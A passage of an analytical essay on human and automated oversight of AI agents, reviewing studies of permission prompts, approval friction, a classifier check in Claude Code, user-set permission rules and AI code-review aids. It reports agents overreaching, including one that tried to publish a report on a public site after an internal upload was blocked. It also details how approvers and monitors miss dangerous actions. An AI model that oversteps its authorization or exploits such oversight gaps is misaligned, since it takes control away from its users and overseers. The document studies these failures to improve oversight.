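The decline occurred even though these students saw fewer than five warnings a day and knew exactly what to refuse. Habituation may not account for all of it, because students who installed a risky app suffered no harm and could have concluded that the rule didn't matter. But both groups had that experience, so it doesn't explain why the changing design did better.

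*From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which a changing design also held attention better. One used brain scans of 25 people, and the other tracked the mouse movements of 80 people on their own computers. Agent products could easily copy this. But the benefit may fade over the years a developer might use an agent, since the students with the changing design were also rejecting fewer risky apps by the third week.

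In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues also raise the possibility that habituation to routine notifications carries over to security warnings. Permission prompts seem especially exposed to this because a request to run the tests and a request to delete a database often appear in the same box with the same two buttons.

### Making approval take effort

Designers can also add friction, meaning something the person must do before the approve button works. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several kinds in *Your Attention Please*. In their first experiment, 2,277 online workers who tried to play a game saw what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install software. The dialog listed the publisher as Microsoft for some workers and as "Miicr0s0ft", spelled with zeros, for others.

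With an ordinary dialog, 63% of people installed the genuine software and 61% installed the suspicious software, so the publisher's name made almost no difference. When the dialog animated a highlight toward the name and disabled the install button for five seconds, 60% still installed the genuine software, but only 31% installed the suspicious software. A good approval interface should likewise stop bad requests without stopping many more good ones.

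The same delay did worse in a second experiment, where the dialog asked for access to files. People granted a harmless request 57% of the time with the ordinary dialog, 36% with the five-second delay and 24% with a ten-second delay. For a dangerous request, the figures were 51%, 27% and 19%. The delays seem to have discouraged people from granting requests, whether harmless or dangerous. These groups had fewer than 40 people each, but the result adds to the doubts about temporarily disabling an "approve" button.

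A third experiment tested friction after participants had grown used to dismissing the same dialog. After many repetitions, one line in the dialog changed to an instruction to click "no" instead. Only 14% of those with the ordinary dialog noticed the first time. Printing the line in yellow on black hardly helped (15%), although it had worked well in the first experiment, when the colors were new to people. Of those who had to swipe the mouse across the line before answering, 58% noticed, as did 73% of those who had to retype it.

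In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated a follow-up to this experiment that varied how many dialogs people saw before the line changed. The table gives the share who noticed the change the first time.

| Dialogs before the change | Ordinary, original study | Swipe, original study | Ordinary, replication | Swipe, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
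| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

Swiping worked better than the ordinary dialog every time. In the original study, people did not seem to habituate to it, but in the replication it lost about a third of its effect within 20 dialogs. By then a typical person took 4.7 seconds to answer with the swipe and 2.0 seconds without it. At a hundred prompts a day, the swipe would add four and a half minutes, which is acceptable if people tolerate the nuisance. Some would presumably switch the prompts off, so it seems best to add friction only to the few actions that could do real damage.

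People had nothing to lose in most of these experiments. Busse and colleagues therefore ran a second study, with 1,236 people, in which a mistake could cost money. Participants had to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse messages signed by "Unknown". Some of them earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole sum whenever they accepted a message from "Unknown". The small bonus cut the share of "Unknown" messages that people accepted by 12 percentage points, and the large one cut it by 14.

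### When the software refuses

Researchers have tested a stronger measure than friction in hospital software. Clinicians order drugs on a computer that can warn them about dangerous combinations. But *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) notes that studies of these systems had found only modest benefits, because clinicians responded to so few alerts.

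*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a nearly hard stop, an alert that blocks an order but allows limited exceptions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians to two groups. In one, the software blocked orders that would combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Clinicians could get around the block by phoning the pharmacy or entering one specific medical reason. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned clinicians to warn them about the combination, as was already standard practice.

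With the hard stop, clinicians gave up the order after 57% of 194 alerts, meaning they didn't place it again within ten minutes. In the comparison group, they gave up the order in 13.5% of the 148 cases where an alert would have appeared. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

The hospital's ethics board halted the trial early to protect patients from the alert, though it had at first questioned whether it was right to withhold the alert from half of the clinicians, because it seemed so obviously useful. One patient had waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, had not received it to prevent infection. Two others had gone without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

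The trial's main measure did not capture this problem, because it counted every abandoned order as a success even if the patient needed the drug. Four delays among roughly 110 abandoned orders might be acceptable if the alert prevented enough bleeding, but the researchers would have needed to review more patient records to find out how much it prevented.

A hard stop for agents could require a colleague's consent before anything deletes production data. This makes sense for actions that can wait, but when an engineer is trying to restore a failing service at night, waiting for consent could do more harm than the agent would.

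### Planted test items

Bad requests remain rare even with friction and hard stops. Airport security addresses the same problem by using X-ray software that occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they spotted it. This makes threats less rare and measures how many the screener catches.

An agent could likewise test approvers by requesting permission for dangerous commands that it would not run even if they were approved. The company could then directly estimate what share of dangerous commands its approvers reject.

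Making threats common enough to keep people alert would require many more tests. In the earlier example with 10 unwanted changes among 1,000, the software would have to plant 100 fake ones to raise the base rate from 1% to 10%. False alarms would probably rise too, as they did in the visual-search experiments. And if the planted commands are all crude, such as wiping a whole disk, approvers may learn to spot only those. A handful of realistic tests a month for measurement seems easier to justify than a hundred for training.

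### One dangerous command per session

The largest experiment on permission prompts used Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran, even if testers approved them.

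The testers blocked the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through Claude Code's automated check, a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action and blocks whatever looks destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user authorized. The check blocked 89% of the commands, however long the session had lasted. The published counts are enough to reconstruct how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

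| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers blocked 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

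These figures probably exaggerate how badly people do in real work. The testers had no stake in the code, so they had less reason to worry about a command that would wipe a folder. In the study by Busse and colleagues, small sums of money improved results by 12 to 14 points. An equal gain here would roughly double the catch rate, to a little over a quarter. This estimate is rough because the tasks were so different and because people working on their own code are often in a hurry.

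Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 13% of those too, they weren't distinguishing dangerous prompts from harmless ones at all. If they refused about 3%, as Claude Code's users do in ordinary use, they had some ability to recognize danger but seldom used it. The company also doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case the fall from 17% to 5% partly reflects differences between testers.

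Another caveat is that a company was testing a feature it sells, on commands it considered clearly dangerous. A check is likely to do well on the kinds of danger its makers had in mind. Even so, 13.6% does not look like effective oversight, because most of the dangerous commands would have gone through even if the true rate were three times as high.

### Rules set in advance

If people approve too readily when an agent interrupts them, they might decide better beforehand, when they are calm and have time to think. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody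 had requested.

In the first group, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second group, of 44 people, a language model reviewed the actions first. It let 8 harmless ones run and referred the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant. The 35 people in the third group first set a standing rule (allow, ask each time or never allow) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

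Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 points less overreach than approval of each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from approval of each action remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited more than half of the standing-rules group later than the other groups, which weakens the randomization, but the gap was similar, at 25.0 points, among people who took part before the late recruitment.

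The rules had so little effect because most of them still left the decision to a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 attempts at overreach in this group, the "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 led to prompts. People approved 133 of those prompts, so 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran had a person's explicit approval.

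The few firm refusals worked fairly well. They stopped 31 cases of overreach but also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". Their choice was understandable, since they couldn't know what the assistant would attempt later. In practice, though, "ask" postponed the decision to a moment when people often said yes, so it was a less cautious middle option than it looks.

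People with standing rules also approved more of the prompts they saw:

| Overreach action | Approved when every action needed approval | Approved when a standing rule said "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
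| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly about the trip | 7 of 34 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |

Part of this is a selection effect, because people who felt strongly about a category could choose "never" and would then see no prompts about it. But selection can't explain all of it, because even counting automatic decisions, 60% of the overreach ran in the group with standing rules, compared with 40% in the group that approved every action. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, since people with standing rules spent about 9 seconds on each prompt and the others about 8. Perhaps setting some rules made people feel they had already been careful, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

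The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but setting them up took time, so the total time hardly changed over one simulated day. The saving would grow over months. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so a product team that relied on user satisfaction would have had no reason to suspect that one design let through 50% more overreach than another.

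Yan suggests creating rules from repeated decisions. After someone has approved several messages to the same colleague, the software could offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. This would replace some of the "ask" rules with real decisions, based on cases the person has seen. It would also make careless approvals permanent, so the offer should perhaps list the earlier approvals and let the person review them.

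### Why the two catch rates are so far apart

The people who approved every action in the simulated day saw 238 overreach prompts between them and refused 142, a catch rate of 60%. They refused only about 6% of the required actions. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, even though their commands were more plainly harmful than a lounge pass. The studies differed in several ways at once:

| | Coding sessions | Simulated day |
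|---|---|---|
| Participants | Professional testers | People without software backgrounds |
| Bad requests | 1 per session | 7 of 18 |
| Content of the prompt | A command | A plain description |
| Main activity | Coding | Answering the prompts |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | Not published | About 6% |

The two catch rates don't measure quite the same thing. The simulated day counts approving the airport call as a miss, even for someone who understood that the assistant would make the call and was happy for it to do so. Without that call, the catch rate in the simulated day would be 68%. But the standing-rules group also saw 56 prompts for actions they had said before the task should never happen, and they approved 24 of them, though some people had presumably changed their minds. Counting harmless approvals as misses makes the 60% too low, so the real gap between the studies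 is probably wider than 46 points.

Session length explains very little of the gap. Even early on, when Anthropic's testers had seen few prompts, they blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands, which is still 43 points below 60%. Length could matter more if the testers were already habituated from months of clicking through similar prompts at work.

The base rate probably explains more of the gap between the two agent studies. In the money study by Busse and colleagues, some participants saw one routine dialog before the test began, and after that about half of the messages were bad. Others saw 20 routine dialogs first, and then about 7% of the messages were bad. The second group accepted bad messages at a rate 16 percentage points higher (95% interval 9 to 23). That difference reflects both the rarity of bad messages and the repetition of routine ones, and it is about a third of the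 size of the gap between the agent studies. The comparison is loose because one bad command in a long session is rarer than 7%.

Some evidence also suggests that the base rate of overreach doesn't have a large effect on how much of it people catch. In the simulated day, the automated reviewer removed eight harmless prompts, which raised the share of overreach among the prompts its group saw from 39% to 70%. That group caught 54% of the overreach, slightly less than the people who saw every prompt. Making overreach more common may not help above a certain level, and 39% is already high enough that people wouldn't assume the next prompt is harmless.

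That leaves the wording and the setting. Nobody needs training to object to "Read your private messages", and each prompt in the simulated day also gave the amount, recipient or data involved. A coding agent is more likely to ask for permission to run something like this:

```text
rm -rf build/ ../shared/invoices/
```

The command deletes a folder of temporary files, which is routine, and also a folder of invoices outside the project. An approver has to read as far as the second path and know that `rm -rf` deletes without asking and that the two dots lead out of the current folder. A prompt saying "Permanently delete the build folder and a folder of invoices outside this project" would remove most of that work. Such a prompt might not help much if the person is thinking about something else, as coders usually are when a prompt appears, whereas participants in the simulated day had nothing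 to do except answer prompts.

I would be wrong to assign exact shares to these two causes, and a simple experiment could separate them.

In the middle of the same coding task, half of the testers would see a dangerous command as written, and the other half would see a plain description of it. With 1,053 people, the trial could reliably detect a rise from about 14% to 20% in the share of testers who catch the command.

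However, a person or a program has to write the plain description. Yan wrote the descriptions for the simulated day by hand, and separately tested whether a language model could sort real tools by their consequences. In a simulation of "never" rules based on the model's labels, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have stopped. The model also judged each tool by its general description, so it couldn't have told a harmless use of `rm` from a harmful one.

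### Letting software answer the routine prompts

The other way to spare people's attention is to stop asking them about most actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. The check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

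In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 10 of them unwanted, a check with these rates would stop about 8 unwanted changes and 4 harmless ones. The fairly good human approver also stopped 8 unwanted changes but wrongly rejected about 50 others. About two in three of the check's rejections would therefore be correct, compared with one in seven of the human's.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (the pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Users know what they meant, so in principle they should be better than the check at catching this kind of overreach. The testers did poorly on the commands that the check missed, but they were working on someone else's project, so their results don't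 settle whether users would do better on their own. Anthropic says that the check shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

A different kind of software tries to predict what each user would decide. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected choices from 205 people about which personal data an assistant could share. Their model predicted those choices with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% for its high-confidence predictions. Prediction suits matters of taste, such as whether an app may know someone's birthday. It is less suitable for catching dangerous actions, because the model learns people's mistakes along with their preferences. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so a model that predicted their decisions perfectly would have approved the same share.

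Designers must also decide what happens after the software flags an action. In the simulated day, the automated reviewer flagged all seven cases of overreach but left the decision to people, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also 3 of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport.

Claude Code's check blocks the actions it flags. The agent then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user, and the software returns to ordinary prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A mistaken block therefore usually means only a retry, whereas the hospital's hard stop could make a patient miss three days of treatment. But the agent's alternative can be worse than its first attempt. In one case Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish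 the report on a public code-sharing site, which the check also blocked.

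## Tests of AI summaries, highlights and review comments

Unlike Claude Code's automated check, which can block an action on its own, most AI tools for code review leave the decision to the reviewer. They try to make it easier by summarizing the change, highlighting risky lines or commenting on likely defects. The survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) asked developers how they use AI for review, and 79% said they used it to understand pull requests, while 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention.

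Pointing reviewers to the right lines should help them catch more defects. But they may then stop looking elsewhere, which would make them more likely to miss defects that the tool didn't flag.

### Starting from an AI review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 professional developers to review short Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs, from duplicated code and misleading comments to logic errors. Developers worked unaided in one condition, started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) in another, and started from a review that listed every planted issue and nothing else in a third. The researchers wrote that last review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was automatic. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their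 own.

| | Unaided | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded issues caught (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, across 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's help made the reviews longer but didn't raise the catch rate. Developers kept 89% of the issues it raised, but many of those were minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The seeded issues averaged 2.2, the extra ones from unaided reviewers 1.8, and the extra ones from ChatGPT 1.6. ChatGPT also missed a serious bug in which a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16.

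The unchanged catch rate is surprising, because ChatGPT's reviews listed 42% of the seeded issues on average. If developers had kept 89% of those and searched for the rest as well as unaided reviewers did, they would have caught about two-thirds of all the seeded issues. They caught half, which implies that they found only about 22% of the issues ChatGPT had missed. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians. Unaided reviewers would also have caught fewer than half of the issues ChatGPT missed if, as is probable, ChatGPT listed the easier ones.

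The developers' comments also covered fewer different lines when they started from an AI review, partly because everyone who kept the same ChatGPT comment marked the same lines. Even so, two reviewers who start from the same AI review are likely to miss the same things. In the earlier experiment on human comments, seeing a colleague's remark about one bug didn't make reviewers miss other types of bug, possibly because a single remark looks less like a finished review.

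Developers given the complete review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those who wrote theirs from scratch. Even correct comments take time to check. The differences in time and confidence weren't statistically significant, but the AI reviews clearly didn't produce the expected time saving.

Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the experiment no longer measures what AI reviewers can find. The way people responded to the reviews may have changed less. The complete review is the closest of the three to what a very good modern tool would produce, and developers usually passed along everything it listed. But it included every seeded issue, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice a single serious defect that such a tool missed.

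### How much the highlights must cover

Suppose an unaided reviewer catches 55% of defects. With highlights, the same reviewer catches 90% of the defects inside the highlighted regions but only 20% of those outside. If the highlights cover a share *h* of the defects, then:

catch rate with highlights = 0.9*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*) = 0.2 + 0.7*h*

| Share of defects that the highlights cover | Catch rate with highlights | Change from 55% |
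|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | −28 points |
| 30% | 41% | −14 points |
| 50% | 55% | None |
| 70% | 69% | +14 points |
| 90% | 83% | +28 points |

With these invented numbers, highlights help only if they cover more than half of the defects. In general, the share they need to cover is:

(unaided rate − rate outside) / (rate inside − rate outside)

Highlights need less coverage to be useful when reviewers would catch few defects without them. A reviewer skimming a 2,000-line change might catch only 30% of its defects unaided. If the catch rates inside and outside the highlights stay the same as before, coverage above 14% would be enough. So a mediocre tool could improve the review of a huge change but worsen the review of a small one that the reviewer would otherwise have read properly.

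The formula also counts every defect equally. If a tool covers 70% of defects, but mostly harmless ones, the overall catch rate rises while the catch rate for serious defects falls. A team choosing a tool therefore needs to know how well it covers the defects that would make someone reject a change.

### Highlighting what a model is unsure about

A review interface can highlight code that the model generated with low probability. Language models write text in small pieces called tokens and assign a probability to each possible next token. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested highlights based on these probabilities with 30 programmers. Each programmer had up to ten minutes to repair each of three flawed pieces of code from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. One piece had no highlights, one had highlights on low-probability tokens,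 and one had highlights on tokens that a programmer would probably need to edit.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Share of tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the likely-edit highlights than with the low-probability ones. The differences in tests passed could easily be chance.

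Low probability is a poor sign of a defect. When a model names a new variable, it has many good options, so each one gets a low probability. It can also give wrong code a high probability. In these tasks, the low-probability highlights often fell on correct code, including a comment and the word that begins a function.

The likely-edit highlights were much closer to an answer key. Vasconcelos and colleagues had other programmers repair the same three pieces of code, then highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed. A company could train a more general predictor on records of past edits, but it would presumably be less accurate, so the result is better seen as an upper limit for this kind of aid.

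Even a nearly perfect highlight can mislead. In one task, the code was supposed to write a number in base 7, but it added an extra "0" to every answer. The only highlight marked that "0". Deleting it made all the tests pass, which gave a programmer good reason to stop there, but the code still failed in one case that the tests didn't cover.

Like labels on AI-written code, these highlights can't mark deleted code. In the retry example, they might draw the reviewer's attention to the waiting time between attempts, where several values would have been equally reasonable, and away from the removed input check.

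### Explanations and forced thinking

AI reviewers usually give a reason for each comment, but these reasons may not always help people spot bad advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong) only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. This would make sense if people are trying to save effort, because they can avoid a difficult check by trusting the explanation.

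AI comments in an approval interface should therefore be judged by how quickly a reviewer can confirm or refute them. A reviewer who reads "This change may weaken input validation" has to investigate. A reviewer can confirm "The function no longer rejects `../customers/17`" in seconds if it appears next to the two deleted lines and a test that shows the request going through. A well-written paragraph about secure coding would be more persuasive than the first comment but no easier to check.

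Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by withholding its verdict until they have formed their own. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), an influential study by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that forcing reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people tended to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

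Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing can even make automation bias worse in some settings, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

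Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing on work closer to an agent's. They had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step of the plan, and another considered how the outcome would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

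People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who considered what-if questions, but no type of forcing differed significantly from the control group on this measure. Participants still rated the what-if questions as more helpful.

The study's raw and adjusted results conflict. Raw accuracy was highest with the assumption questions, but after adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the model links those questions to less accurate judgments than in the control group. The model also makes the tasks with planted errors look easier, although people did worse on them. Backwards coding of the outcome could explain these reversals, in which case the adjusted result would favor the assumption questions. Until this is resolved, the experiment offers little support for adding either kind of question to an approval screen.

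### Comparing the change with the request

An AI aid can also look for overreach. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe ARCTIC, a system at Meta that compares what a developer asked for with what the agent did. It works in four steps:

1. A language model infers the developer's goals from the conversation with the agent, the agent's plan, the title and description of the change, and linked documents. It doesn't see the code. For the retry change, it might write "keep invoices loading when the network briefly fails".
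2. A model translates the diff back into a numbered list of changes, without seeing the conversation or the description. The list might include "tries the request up to three times" and "removes the check on the invoice number".
3. A model compares the goals with the list and scores the gap, which the researchers call drift, from 0 to 100. Unmet goals raise the score, and so do unrequested changes that are risky or clearly out of scope. Helpful extras, such as a missing safety check, don't count.
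4. A separate feature called Spotlight ranks the parts of the diff that most need a person's attention. One pass proposes regions, and a second discards any that fail one of five tests, such as whether the claim about the code is correct. The interface shows the most severe few.

This design cleverly keeps the diff and the conversation apart. If the model writing the list had already read "adds retries", it might repeat that and overlook the deletion. The separation is incomplete because the inferred goals draw on the agent's replies and on a description that the agent may have written. If the agent had mentioned "simplifying validation", ARCTIC could treat the deletion as something the developer wanted.

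On 121 AI-written changes, about one in eight of the goals the system inferred were wrong, and it missed about one in eight of the real ones. Requested work can look like overreach if the system misses the goal behind it, and real overreach can look justified if the system invents a goal for it.

To test the drift score, researchers rated 118 changes by hand, using the same five categories as ARCTIC. The agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.907. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

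kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts by the square of its distance, so a rating that is four categories off counts sixteen times as much as one that is a single category off. A high value therefore means that ARCTIC rarely made large errors. It still put only 76 of the 118 changes (64%) in the right category:

| Human rating | Changes | Same rating from ARCTIC |
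|---|---|---|
| Perfect alignment (0–10) | 24 | 20 |
| Minor drift (11–25) | 18 | 14 |
| Moderate drift (26–50) | 20 | 7 |
| Significant drift (51–75) | 25 | 9 |
| Major drift (76–100) | 31 | 26 |

ARCTIC did worst in the middle categories, matching the human rating for only 16 of 45 changes with moderate or significant drift. Many of the changes that most need careful review may fall in these categories, because they do most of what the developer asked but also something risky.

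The researchers deliberately chose similar numbers of changes for each category, but real work wouldn't have that balance. In the test, ARCTIC flagged some level of drift in 4 of the 24 well-aligned changes and in all but 1 of the 94 drifting ones. At those rates, if 900 of 1,000 changes matched the request, it would flag about 150 good changes and 99 drifting ones. Ignoring minor drift would remove many of the false alarms, but also some real cases.

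Spotlight performed much worse than the drift score. On 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem, one of Spotlight's top five regions matched the problem's location in only 9.8% of cases, compared with 3.0% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. Some of Spotlight's other regions may have contained real defects that the human reviewers had overlooked, which the test would count as misses.

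Spotlight's findings matched about 10% of the individual problems that reviewers had raised. At that coverage, the reviewer in the invented example would catch 27% of defects instead of 55%. Real reviewers might ignore Spotlight's regions more readily than the invented one does, and Maddila and colleagues didn't measure how the regions affect what people read. But the figure shows how well people would still have to review everything else for such an aid to be worthwhile.

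An empty list of regions could be even more misleading. Spotlight's score for deciding whether a change needed any comment was 0.582 on the problematic changes and 0.594 on all 298 changes tested, including 90 with no known problem. If these scores are the share of changes it judged correctly, it flagged nothing in about 42% of the problematic changes and flagged something in about 38% of the others, so a reviewer could learn little from whether it flagged anything.

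### What happened when developers saw the score

Meta introduced ARCTIC gradually in the spring of 2026. To test whether the drift score changed what authors did, Maddila and colleagues compared earlier and later versions of 193 changes that had started with a score above 25. The score fell by an average of 11.82 points between versions. The drop was 5.76 points larger when authors had seen the score (94 changes) than when they hadn't (99 changes).

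The evidence for this effect is weak. The reported p-value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, and a second test that makes fewer assumptions about the data gave 0.063. Authors also chose whether to use the new interface that showed the score, so the group that saw it may have included more careful people or easier changes.

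Some of the overall fall would probably have happened even if the code hadn't improved. ARCTIC's scores differ from human scores by about 10 points on average, and the researchers selected changes whose first score was high. Some of those scores were high by accident and would tend to fall on a second measurement. This affects both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the 11.82-point fall reflects better code.

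Showing the score to authors makes sense because they know what they asked for. But Meta also uses ARCTIC to partly replace the reviewers it was meant to help. When drift is low and Spotlight has no findings, the author can confirm that the change is correct and submit it without waiting for a colleague's review.

Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has traced a defect to a self-reviewed change, but developers later reverted (undid) 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of standard ones. The researchers consider this acceptable for an early version. But the system chose self-reviewed changes for their low risk, so a revert rate nearly twice that of standard changes is a bad sign if the difference is real.

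The apparent effect may not be real. The researchers don't report how many changes were self-reviewed, so a rate of 0.33% could mean one revert in 300 changes or ten in 3,000. One revert would be almost no evidence, but ten would justify a closer look. Developers also revert changes for reasons other than defects, such as a change of plan. The absence of known defects is weak reassurance too, because someone has to find a defect and trace it to its source, and silent defects can take months to appear.

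### When and where to show AI comments

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after reviewers have finished their own. In the invented example, reviewers then no longer miss defects because the highlights narrowed their attention. If the reviewer first catches 55% of defects everywhere, and the highlights then raise this to 90% inside the regions they cover, even 10% coverage lifts the total slightly, to 58.5%. But reviewers who know an AI review is coming may put less effort into their own. Reading the code before the comments also takes longer than going straight to the comments.

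In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of WirelessCar, a Swedish company, each reviewed two pull requests. An AI assistant gave them a summary and possible issues at the start of one review, and only answered questions in the other. Participants generally preferred getting the summary first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code, though some preferred asking questions when they knew the code well.

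One participant worried about becoming "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. As a compromise, they proposed starting with a summary of what the code does, looking for problems alone, and then asking the AI whether there are any more. This seems to suit large changes, but the summary can also narrow attention if it leaves something out, such as the deleted input check. ARCTIC's list of changes would be safer than a description of the purpose, if it mentions deletions. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues studied preferences and didn't count how many defects people caught, so their study doesn't show which order works best.

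Placement also affects whether people act on AI comments. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied AI review tools on GitHub. Comments on specific blocks of code led to changes 6.5% to 19.2% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 0.9% to 4.2% for tools that commented on a whole file at once. Of 30 comments about entire pull requests, examined separately, only one had any effect. Human comments led to changes 60% of the time.

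A comment beside the relevant line saves the reader from having to find that line, which fits the idea that people use advice when it is easy to check. But the tools differed in other ways too. The most successful one also gave its model over 400 words of instructions, including one to avoid generalities, while the most widely used one asked only for a brief review. And a comment that leads to a change isn't necessarily correct, since developers sometimes make a harmless edit just to settle the matter.

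Developers acted somewhat more often on comments they had requested than on automatic ones. In the most popular tool, they acted on 12.8% of valid requested comments and 6.8% of valid automatic ones. Developers may have requested comments mainly when they needed help, so making every tool request-only wouldn't necessarily double the share of comments they act on.

Irrelevant comments are a problem in themselves because people learn to skip them. Maddila and colleagues found that only 2% of comments from Meta's existing AI reviewer concerned security, compared with 19% of human comments, while 31% concerned conventions and best practices, compared with 7% of human comments. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human sample included only comments that had led to a change, while the AI sample also included ignored ones. Still, a security warning is easy to overlook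 among fifteen comments about conventions.

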